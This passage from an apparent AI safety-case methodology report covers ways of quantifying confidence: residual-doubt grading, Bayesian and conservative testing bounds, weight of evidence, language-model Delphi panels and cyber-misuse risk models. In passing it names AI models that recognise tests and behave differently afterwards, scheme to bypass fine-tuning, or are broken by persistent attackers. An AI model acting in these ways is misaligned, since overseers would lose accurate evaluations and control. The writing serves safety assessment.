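Some defeaters survive every attempt to remove them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to withstand two faults, which could one day encounter three. They grade such doubts by risk, meaning likelihood multiplied by consequences, and compare the risk with a threshold set for the system:

- Significant: this doubt alone exceeds the threshold. It cannot remain as a residual doubt, so the developer has to eliminate or reduce it.
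- Minor: this doubt alone is below the threshold, but many like it could together exceed it.
- Manageable: a category of minor doubts whose number and combined risk the developer has kept below the threshold.
- Negligible: even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold together.

Their example of minor doubts comes from software that checks program code automatically but cannot settle every question, so people review the rest and sometimes make mistakes. Ten such reviews might be acceptable, but a hundred might not be. To use invented figures, if the threshold were an expected loss of $1 million a year and each review added $20,000, ten reviews would add $200,000 and a hundred would add $2 million. When the developer finishes the case, every remaining doubt must be either negligible or both minor and manageable.

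Bloomfield and Rushby also sort residual doubts by where they arise. A deductiveness doubt concerns whether the premises, even if true, guarantee the conclusion. An evidential doubt concerns a small but systematic weakness in the evidence. An interior doubt concerns whether a valid reasoning step applies in this setting. If the assessors have identified all the residual doubts, the claim can be false only if at least one of them is warranted, so

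P(claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts).

With invented values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, the chance that the claim is false is at most 0.06. The formula requires that all the doubts have been identified, which is difficult, and it provides no way to find them. Barrett and colleagues tentatively propose a further category, contextual doubt, for outside developments that the developer cannot control.

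Barrett and colleagues had trouble grading the doubt about detection. To keep the exercise going, they assumed that monitoring would eventually find every novel attack and that only the one-day limit was in doubt. To accept that doubt, the developer needs to estimate how likely an attack is to go unnoticed for more than a day and how much harm it would do. But the argument relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee novel attacks, and for the same reason, the risk that remains despite monitoring is hard to estimate.

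The neighbouring branch's $1 billion limit on losses does not help, because the evidence for it leaves out damage done before detection. Without some other limit on the harm, the developer has no good grounds for calling the doubt minor. Barrett and colleagues suggest basing the argument more on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks that nobody predicted. That would need its own evidence, but a company does not need to know exactly which attack will disrupt its services to test whether it can restore them.

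### Strength of knowledge

Researchers at the Norwegian risk-management company DNV and two universities have proposed a simpler test for deciding what to do with a doubtful claim. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, rate a leaf claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. Otherwise the claim is uncertain. Strong knowledge has to meet all four of their criteria:

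- Direction: the evidence points consistently one way, there is enough of it, it is representative, and somebody has actively looked for counterevidence.
- Interpretation: the meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial, and the assessors have tried to expose biases and hidden assumptions.
- Source: the people who supply the evidence are trusted and have no conflict of interest, or a trusted party without one has verified it.
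- Method: the assessors used recognised methods correctly, or qualified independent experts have judged a new method suitable.

The argument can still assume a claim that fails the test if somebody can reliably enforce the claim, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. If the matter is outside the developer's control, the developer can also make the case conditional on somebody else controlling it.

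The detection subclaim fails both tests. Nine fast drills and one slow one don't consistently support "all", and staging unknown attacks is not an established method. The company also can't treat the subclaim as an assumption, because it has no reliable way to notice the attacks it misses. The subclaim is therefore uncertain.

Hafver and colleagues then combine these ratings using a rule that distinguishes the sub-argument (the combined subclaims) from the justification (which corresponds to a side-claim). The parent claim takes the value of the sub-argument if the justification is true, and is uncertain if the justification is uncertain or false.

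| Sub-argument | Justification is true | Justification is uncertain or false |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Uncertain |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| False | False | Uncertain |

They illustrate the rule with a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure close up. The developer has tested the slightly different claim that the tool finds as many cracks in a set of test images as an expert looking at the same images. The knowledge behind this result is strong, so the sub-argument is true.

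The justification is that an expert's performance on images represents their performance on site. Hafver and colleagues attach the defeater that experts might find more cracks on site, where they could presumably change their angle or touch the surface. Nobody has strong knowledge of whether this is true, so the justification is uncertain, and so is the top claim. Hafver and colleagues also assume that the photographs cover at least the areas planned for physical inspection, and they are comfortable with this assumption because they can check it.

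More test images would not change this result, since the doubt is about how judgments from photographs compare with physical inspection. To resolve it, the developer would have to send experts to inspect structures that they or their colleagues have also judged from photographs.

The bottom row of the table is less convincing. When the justification is true and the sub-argument is false, the rule makes the parent claim false. That is correct if the subclaims and the parent claim are equivalent. In the seven-day argument they are not, because quick revision can offset slow detection. If the side-claim on sequence is accepted as true, the rule would make the parent claim false when it should only be "uncertain". Assurance 2.0 avoids this mistake, although it treats side-claims and subclaims alike.

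Hafver and colleagues note that their rule has a probabilistic version, if 0.5 stands for complete ignorance. With P(A) for the sub-argument and P(B) for the justification,

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B)).

With 0.95 for the crack tool's test result and 0.5 for the justification, the formula gives 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725. They warn against using this formula because the figure looks more precise than the knowledge behind it. Here the figure could also make the tool seem fairly promising when nobody knows whether the comparison is fair.

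Avoiding numbers also has drawbacks. Hafver and colleagues hold that nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties. This is stricter than Assurance 2.0, which tolerates small residual doubts. Many arguments about frontier AI would probably be rated uncertain under this rule, and the rating would not distinguish a case that needs one more study from a hopeless one. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

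### Counting answered objections

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence in a claim as i|n, read "i out of n", where n is the number of reasons for doubt that assessors have identified and i is the number they have eliminated. They call this a Baconian probability, which is neither a fraction nor the chance that the claim is true.

Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. They list six specific doubts about this evidence:

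- The reviewers may have examined an outdated design.
- The review process may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials.
- The users may have been untypical.
- The conditions of use may have been untypical.

They treat the first four of the six doubts as eliminated, so confidence in the claim is 4|6. Assessors count only the most specific doubts in each branch, so these six replace two broader ones in the count.

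Answering more objections does not necessarily make a case better. Suppose one company has answered nine of ten objections to its detection subclaim (9|10). All nine were about clocks, rosters and log formats, and the tenth is that its software cannot detect attacks spread over many accounts. A second company has answered four of five (4|5), including the objection about spread-out attacks, and has yet to explain why the recorded start of one drill is a few minutes out. The second company has the better case despite its lower count, because its remaining objection hardly matters, while the first company's could defeat its argument.

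The total also depends on how finely people divide their objections. The second company could split one answered objection about inaccurate clocks into five, one for each office, and move from 4|5 to 8|9 without learning anything. If an outside reviewer then found nine new problems, the count would fall to 8|18, even though the company would know more about its system. Goodenough and colleagues call the denominator "not so interesting" and direct attention to the doubts that remain. A list of those doubts, with their grades, is more useful to a decision-maker than the count.

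### Whether an answer raises confidence

Under the Baconian count, every answered objection raises confidence. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes eliminative argumentation in the same terms, and Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, presents generating defeaters as a way to increase confidence. In Assurance 2.0, by contrast, a refuted exploratory defeater has no further effect on the claim's rating. Bloomfield and colleagues write that refutation "leaves the original case unscathed", which suggests that it only restores the earlier position. Barrett and colleagues leave the question of whether answered objections raise confidence to further research.

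Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what the assessor believed before the objection came up. Imagine an assessor who would be 90% confident in the detection subclaim if the staff had no warning of the drills, and 50% confident if they did (these numbers are invented). She thinks there is a 30% chance that they were warned. Her confidence is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

She then concludes from duty rosters and interviews that nobody was warned, and her confidence rises to 0.9. A colleague who hadn't considered that someone might have been warned starts at 0.9. His confidence drops to 0.78 when somebody raises the possibility and returns to 0.9 when he sees the same rosters. Both end at 0.9, but only she is more confident than when she started.

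An objection can also indicate how thorough the earlier search for flaws was. If an outsider finds a serious flaw in an hour that the developer missed in a year, there are probably others, and confidence should perhaps stay below its original level even after the developer fixes this one. If several capable reviewers with full access search for months and find only trivial problems, that is evidence for the case. Bloomfield and Rushby want this kind of assurance when they ask for confidence that no credible doubt remains.

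Giving automatic credit for each answer would also reward developers for raising objections they can easily refute, which Gohar and colleagues call "confidence-inflating" defeaters. An answer deserves credit when it supplies new evidence about something that an informed assessor had good reason to doubt. An eleventh check of the clocks would therefore earn almost no credit, while the rosters would earn some.

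## Putting numbers on individual claims

The 0.9 and 0.5 in the roster example were made up. In a real assessment, assessors have to produce a figure for each leaf claim and be able to defend it. They can use test statistics when the claim is about how often something happens. For other claims, they can estimate how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one, question experts, or model the steps that lead to harm.

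### Failure-free tests

Suppose the company rehearses its emergency protocol n times, and the AI system goes offline within a day every time. If the protocol fails with probability p on each occasion, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

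The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the company needs 299 trials without a failure. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000.

Ten clean rehearsals support only the claim that the protocol fails less than 26% of the time. At one rehearsal a week, the company would need almost six years to reach 299 rehearsals, and a single failure would raise the number needed for the same claim to 473. The staff caught nine of the ten detection drills within a day, which supports the claim that they would catch at least about 60% of such attacks in that time.

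The 95% here describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, at most 5% of test series this long would have no failures. This is different from being 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, because that confidence also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests.

### Prior beliefs about the failure rate

In Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible they find each failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. The uniform prior, a common choice, treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. With this prior, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below x after n trials without a failure is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. For 300 trials and a rate of 1%, this gives 95.1%, almost the same figure as before.

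The uniform prior describes an odd state of mind, even though the agreement makes it look harmless. Before testing, the assessor is 50% confident that the system fails more than half the time, and a handful of trials will rule that out. Someone who knows the system might worry instead that it fails 2% of the time, which takes many more trials to rule out.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for a belief they can defend, and assumes the worst about everything else. For example, the assessor might have confidence θ, from the design of the protocol, that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and no view on how the rest of their belief is spread. The claim to be supported is that it fails less than 1% of the time. In the worst case, a good protocol fails exactly once in 1,000 uses and a bad one fails just over 1% of the time, where it has the best chance of passing the tests.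 After n clean trials, confidence in the claim is therefore at least

θ × 0.999ⁿ / (θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ).

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | Guaranteed confidence after 300 clean trials that it is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 99.3% |

The same 300 trials can leave an assessor with almost any level of confidence, depending on the assessor's prior belief. If that belief concerns only the 1% limit, clean trials never raise the guaranteed level of confidence. In the worst case, good and bad protocols fall on either side of 1%, so close together that no number of clean trials can distinguish them. Testing helps in this calculation only if the assessor already had some reason to believe a stronger claim than the one the developer wants to make.

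A safety case can supply that reason. Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors can combine their confidence in an argument with failure-free testing or early use to get credible worst-case estimates of long-term reliability. But their prior confidence in a machine-learning system may be low, because its design gives little reason to expect good behaviour.

### When tests differ from use

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and that the system will meet the same mix of situations in use as in testing. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI models. Suppose a tester writes 30 harmful requests and rephrases each one ten times. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, the tester has run 30 trials instead of 300, and finding no failures shows only that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

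Attackers also choose what to ask, and they can keep trying. If each of 100 different attempts independently has a 1% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A low failure rate per request is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards will stop a persistent attacker.

The tested system may also differ from the one attackers use. The defeaters Barrett and colleagues examine include developers' limited knowledge of how others enhance a model after release, and attackers' possible access to datasets the evaluators lack. A model given better tools, or trained further on such data, could succeed at tasks it failed in the evaluation. A model that recognises tests may also behave differently after them. More trials of the same kind would then give a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test, which is not the rate in actual use.

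### How much a passed test proves

A passed test is weak evidence of safety if an unsafe system would probably have passed it too. Good's measure, which came out of wartime codebreaking by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, expresses this as a number. For a claim C and evidence E, the weight of the evidence is

log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)].

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom is its probability if the claim is false. A weight of zero means the evidence is equally likely either way. The evidence multiplies the odds on the claim by the fraction. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

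In an invented example, a developer asks a model 50 well-known harmful questions, and it refuses them all. Developers routinely train models to refuse such questions, so 98% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones would pass. The ratio is 1.09, and the weight, its base-10 logarithm, is 0.04. An assessor who was 60% confident that the model is safe (odds of 1.5) becomes 62% confident (odds of 1.63).

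The developer then gives skilled attackers two weeks to break the model's safeguards. Suppose 90% of safe models would withstand the attacks, but only 10% of unsafe models would. If this model withstands them, the ratio is 9, the weight is 0.95, and the assessor's confidence rises from 60% to 93%. The second test is more informative even though a safe model is more likely to fail it.

Confidence in a claim can be high even when the evidence for it is weak. A colleague who was already 95% confident would be 95.4% confident after the 50 easy questions, almost entirely because of her earlier opinion. Strong evidence can also leave confidence low. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a medical test that detects every case of a disease but gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by ten, but if only 1% of the population has the disease, someone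 who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use a measure such as Good's to decide whether evidence is strong enough to accept, and the probability of the claim given the evidence, P(C|E), to express confidence in it.

To use Good's measure, an assessor has to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. A monitoring log leaves out missed attacks, so a clean log is almost as likely if the detection subclaim is false as if it is true, and its weight is close to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a case of this problem from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes on returning bombers to decide where to add armour, and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage but 1.11 on the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour where there were no holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

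A similar calculation shows how much a second piece of evidence adds. It multiplies confidence in the claim by P(E2|C and E1) / P(E2|E1), so it helps most when the first piece gave little reason to expect it unless the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues apply this to the two sources for incident monitoring, criminal chat groups and shared threat reports. Suppose the shared reports have left an assessor 60% confident in the detection subclaim, and that good results from the chat groups have a 90% chance if it is true. If the chat groups mostly repeat the reports, good results might have had an 88% chance anyway, and confidence rises only to 61%. If they cover different attacks and the chance was 65%, confidence rises to 83%. (All these figures are invented.)

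Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for sufficient weight and does not explain how experts should arrive at the probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against making a numerical score a rigid criterion. They suggest asking for several probabilities partly because this can expose inconsistent answers. For example, P(C|E)/P(C) must equal P(E|C)/P(E), so an assessor whose answers give 1.6 for the first ratio and 1.1 for the second has made a mistake.

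In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby separate what the evidence measured from what it is supposed to show. For example, the measurement might be ten successful rehearsals of taking an AI system offline, while the useful claim is that the system will go offline within a day in a real emergency. The argument also needs a side-claim that the rehearsals are representative. Confidence in the useful claim is its probability given the measurement, multiplied by confidence in the side-claim. With invented values of 0.9 for that probability and 0.7 for the side-claim, the result is 0.63. The assessor must choose the 0.9 on the assumption that the rehearsals are representative, or doubt about whether they are will count twice.

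### Asking experts in rounds

When tests can't supply the probabilities, assessors usually turn to expert judgement. The Delphi method, developed in the mid-twentieth century, collects these judgements in rounds. Experts give their estimates and reasons separately, a facilitator returns an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives the core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change an answer in response to a good argument, and harder for them to defer to the most senior person.

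*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Assuming business as usual, they put the probability within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Averaging over this many experts gives a fairly stable estimate, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of them share, and there have been few such catastrophes that could reveal one.

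Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both the field of harm and AI development, and that such people are rare. They discussed whether language models could supplement or replace these experts.

### Language models as the panel

Barrett and colleagues built a Delphi panel entirely from language models. They ran 50 instances of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned each instance one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. Each instance estimated the probability of an event, then received a summary of all the answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The process stopped early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted toward instances whose answers had varied less from round to round.

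To make the answers more diverse, they set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 1.5. At 0 the answers were too similar, and at 2 they were useless. Settings between 1 and 1.75 gave similar results.

They validated the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting community. The questions were posted after December 1, 2023, and the model's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, so it could not have learned the outcomes in training. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters and was better calibrated on this set, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The panel also tended to be wrong more often on questions where its instances disagreed more, although this result fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.053).

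Barrett and colleagues consider the comparison unfair to their panel because the human forecasts were taken just before each question closed, sometimes more than six months after the model's knowledge cutoff. But a panel can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 events had happened, a panel that answered 40% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated. The human forecasters' more extreme probabilities may have been more useful even if they were less well calibrated.

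The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber misuse template would be sustained. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5% |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5% |
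| Developers have incentives against a shutdown | 67% ± 6% |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4% |
| Limited visibility of enhancements to the model | 62% ± 7% |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% ± 5% |

Barrett and colleagues see the small standard deviations as a benefit because another assessor can rerun the panel and get nearly the same answer. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong. The 50 experts are copies of one model with different instructions, so they probably share many errors. Giving extra weight to steady answers also gives more influence to an instance that repeats the same mistake.

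The validation also covers a different kind of question, since each Metaculus question had a deadline and a definite answer. "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has neither, and the word "may" makes it hard to dispute. Seven of the eight estimates lie between 62% and 73%, although the defeaters concern quite different things. This suggests that the model may have been rating how reasonable each worry sounds. It is also unclear how to use the 67% for incentives against a shutdown. A company can have such incentives and still switch the system off, so the figure is not the probability that the removal subclaim is false.

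### Quantitative models of AI misuse

Modellers can break a harmful outcome into steps and quantities and have experts estimate each one, instead of asking directly for the outcome's probability. An early attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked eleven experts how much an AI model's ability to solve particular hacking tasks would raise a criminal group's chance of success with malware. The study concluded that the AI models of the time might raise that chance by 5–10%.

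Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went much further. Their team, led from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, built nine models of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each has the same basic form:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

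The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the estimated probabilities that each stage succeeds, given that the previous one did. The modellers first estimate a baseline without useful AI. They then ask how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The benchmarks are Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses vulnerabilities from real software.

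One model covers groups of about ten criminals who use ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. In its baseline, which excludes any effect of AI, the most likely number of active groups is 10, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 1 and 40. The most likely number of attempts per group is 200 a year, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 75 and 500. Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year in total, while multiplying the low values gives 75 and multiplying the high values gives 20,000.

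The figure of 10 groups is an example of how such an input is estimated. Murray and colleagues start from roughly 700 criminals or groups who rent ransomware from its makers, and assume that 200 are groups of the right kind. Of these, they assume that 40% attack firms of this size, 40% both encrypt and steal data, and 29% break in through software vulnerabilities. Multiplying these gives about nine groups, which they round to 10. Their sources disagree widely on the share that both encrypt and steal data, and they chose 40% because it came from the source with "the most directly usable number".

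To estimate the effect of AI in this scenario, the modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part in a two-round Delphi study. For each factor and each level of AI capability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. Each expert made about 50 such estimates per round. The modellers turned the answers into probability distributions and drew from them repeatedly, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to get a distribution for the annual loss. For the other eight scenarios, five simulated experts running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

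In the models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and systems able to solve all the benchmark tasks would increase them considerably more. Uncertainty generally grew with capability. Murray and colleagues do not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

A panel of human experts and a panel of simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high. The human answers also had problems. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Some experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's view,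 but others showed almost no such relationship.

In the models of the two remaining scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, AI reduced expected losses. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder attackers, but part of the reduction seems to come from the width of their ranges. For quantities, the modellers used a distribution with lower limit a, most likely value m and upper limit b, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. With limits of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. If an expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the expected loss could fall even if none of them judged that AI makes attacks less likely.

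*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model to compare the thresholds at which AI companies commit to stronger safeguards. It puts global losses from cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Recent laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk partly by damage above $1 billion. An increase of 0.2% would add $1 billion to the central estimate, and the required increase ranges from 0.1% to 1% across the interval. The comparison is rough because the California law counts damage from a single incident, while the estimate covers a year of losses.

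Anterola and colleagues say they chose their attack volumes and success probabilities themselves, as illustrative values. For biological weapons, they found the public evidence too thin to support any number, and used the model to identify what evidence was missing.

A safety case can use such models directly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calculates an annual risk of harm from surveyed expert judgements and measurements of how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. It lists its assumptions and states that some are false, but argues that all can be made conservative.

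### Numbers without a validated model

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". People tend to trust a numerical risk estimate more than a verbal one because most numerical estimates come from an established method, such as using an insurer's records of similar drivers. An expert's estimate may not. According to the essay, a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with comparable past cases, a reliable theory, or subjective judgement, but only subjective judgement is available for human extinction caused by AI.

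The essay limits this objection to existential risk and says that being quantitative about forecasts is generally good. Parts of a misuse model have better evidence behind them, since criminals have carried out thousands of ransomware attacks, some of which left records. The objection does apply to inferring real attacks from benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data link the two, so they had to ask experts.

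Murray and colleagues defend publishing the numbers anyway, because specific figures let experts see exactly where they disagree and refine the estimates together. In the ransomware baseline, for example, a reader who thinks that 70% of the groups both encrypt and steal data can replace the 40% and get 16 active groups instead of about nine. A statement that the threat is "moderate" would be hard to adjust in this way. They add that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their safety practices, and that early AI models can already help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first.

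This is a good reason to publish the estimates and argue about them, but it doesn't justify approving a deployment on the grounds that a calculated loss falls below a limit, and Murray and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also say that entirely novel AI-enabled attacks, the subject of the seven-day argument, would need a different modelling approach. An assessor who puts the detection subclaim at 0.6 is therefore still relying mainly on judgement.

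## Calculating confidence in the top claim

An assessor who puts the detection subclaim at 0.6 still has to work out how confident to be in the claim about seven days. She starts from the leaf claims and calculates confidence in each parent claim from the figures directly beneath it, until she reaches the top claim. At each step she needs a rule for combining the figures, and the choice of rule makes a large difference. Three subclaims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 can give the parent claim a confidence of 0.55 under one rule and 0.997 under another.

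In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby choose the rule according to why the argument has several subclaims. The parent claim may need all of them, each may support it separately, or each may cover different circumstances. Logically, the assessor accepts the parent claim only if she accepts every subclaim in all three cases, but the cases affect confidence differently. Other methods also match the rule to the type of argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes one with separate templates for one-to-one, conjunctive, disjunctive and alternative arguments.

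Calculating confidence for a step with a single subclaim takes only multiplication. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a subclaim about how thoroughly the tests covered a program supports the claim that the program contains no unreachable code. If the values are 0.8 for the subclaim, 0.95 for the strength of the inference and 0.9 for the side-claim, confidence in the parent claim is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684.

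### Subclaims that must all be true

Suppose the parent claim follows only if three subclaims are all true. As with residual doubts, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their separate chances, which can count some cases twice. Writing c for confidence and d for doubt, this gives the sum of doubts rule:

doubt in the parent ≤ d₁ + d₂ + d₃, so confidence in the parent ≥ c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 2.

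If confidence in three subclaims is 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the doubts are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. These add up to 0.45, so confidence in the top claim is at least 0.55. For n subclaims, this lower bound is the sum of the confidences minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

The rule holds regardless of how the subclaims are related. The doubts add up exactly only when no two of the subclaims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that this happens when the doubts are independent.

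If the subclaims are independent, the assessor can multiply their confidences, which gives 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.612. If they are not, she needs the conditional chain:

confidence in the parent = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Here she estimates confidence in B assuming A is true, and confidence in C assuming A and B are both true. Bloomfield and Rushby use 0.89 and 0.95 for these estimates, which gives 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761. This is higher than the plain product because in their example the subclaims tend to be true together. Three claims cannot all be true more often than the least likely of them, so dependence can raise the result to at most 0.8. It can lower the result to no less than 0.55.

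### Separate lines of evidence for the same claim

Bloomfield and Rushby extend their example by adding static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to the tests for unreachable code. They picture the possible ways in which the parent claim could be false as an area, and each line of evidence as covering part of it. The area that at least one line covers represents confidence in the parent claim:

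confidence in the parent = conf(A) + conf(B) − overlap.

The overlap comes off because the sum counts it twice. If the two lines are independent, the overlap is conf(A) × conf(B), and the formula becomes the product of doubts rule:

doubt in the parent = d₁ × d₂.

If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so together they give 99.5% confidence.

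If one line covers only concerns that the other also covers, the overlap equals the smaller confidence and the formula gives the larger confidence, so the weaker line adds nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such an argument in itself, but the larger confidence is a safe estimate when nobody can show that two lines are independent. For testing and static analysis, that estimate would be 95%.

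They note that violations of independence can change the result more when confidence in each line is low. For two lines at 49% each, the product of doubts gives 74% confidence, but the true value could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. For a safety decision, though, the relative error in the doubt may matter more, and that error is larger for strong evidence. If testing and static analysis overlap completely, the doubt is 5% instead of 0.5%, ten times as much. For the two weak lines, it is 51% instead of 26%, about twice as much.

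An unlikely common flaw can cause most of this error. Suppose that the drills and the incident records give 95% and 90% confidence in the detection subclaim, and that there is a 4% chance of a blind spot in the monitoring system that makes both worthless. (These numbers are invented.) If the two lines of evidence are otherwise independent, the remaining doubt is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.041, where 0.0104 and 0.0625 are the chances that the drills and the records fail for other reasons. Confidence is therefore about 95.9%, instead of the 99.5% that full independence would give. Adding more lines of evidence cannot raise confidence above 96% if they all depend on the same monitoring system.

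### Subclaims for different circumstances

Some arguments divide up the circumstances a system may meet and make a subclaim about each. Bloomfield and Rushby take a system with two hazards and point out that it needs three subclaims, because the hazards can also occur together. They attribute 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone and 10% to everything else. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the corresponding subclaims, the weighted average is

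0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905.

They then multiply by 99%, their confidence in the side-claim that the three cases are separate and complete, which gives 89.6%.

The average is appropriate if the parent claim concerns whichever circumstance arises, but too high if the parent claim has to hold in all of them. Suppose an assessor expects 70% of novel attacks to use a single customer account and 30% to use many. She is 95% confident that monitoring would catch an attack of the first type within a day, and 60% confident for the second. Her confidence that it would catch the next novel attack in time is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845. But the detection subclaim is about "all" attacks, so monitoring has to work for both types. Her confidence in that can be at most 0.6, and would be 0.57 if the two were independent. Averaging can also hide a very weak subclaim among many strong ones,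 which is why Bloomfield and Rushby check soundness before calculating anything.

### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the example from Bloomfield and Rushby, with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Rule | When it applies | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All subclaims are needed, and their relationship is unknown | 0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8 − 2 | 0.55 |
| Product | All subclaims are needed, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
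| Conditional chain | All subclaims are needed, and some depend on others | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Plain average | Subclaims cover separate circumstances of equal weight | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | Subclaims cover separate circumstances of unequal weight | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| Maximum | Lines of evidence overlap completely | Largest of the three | 0.9 |
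| Product of doubts | Lines of evidence are independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

(Bloomfield and Rushby print the weighted average with 0.85 and 0.8 swapped, which would give 0.86, but their result of 0.865 matches the order used here.)

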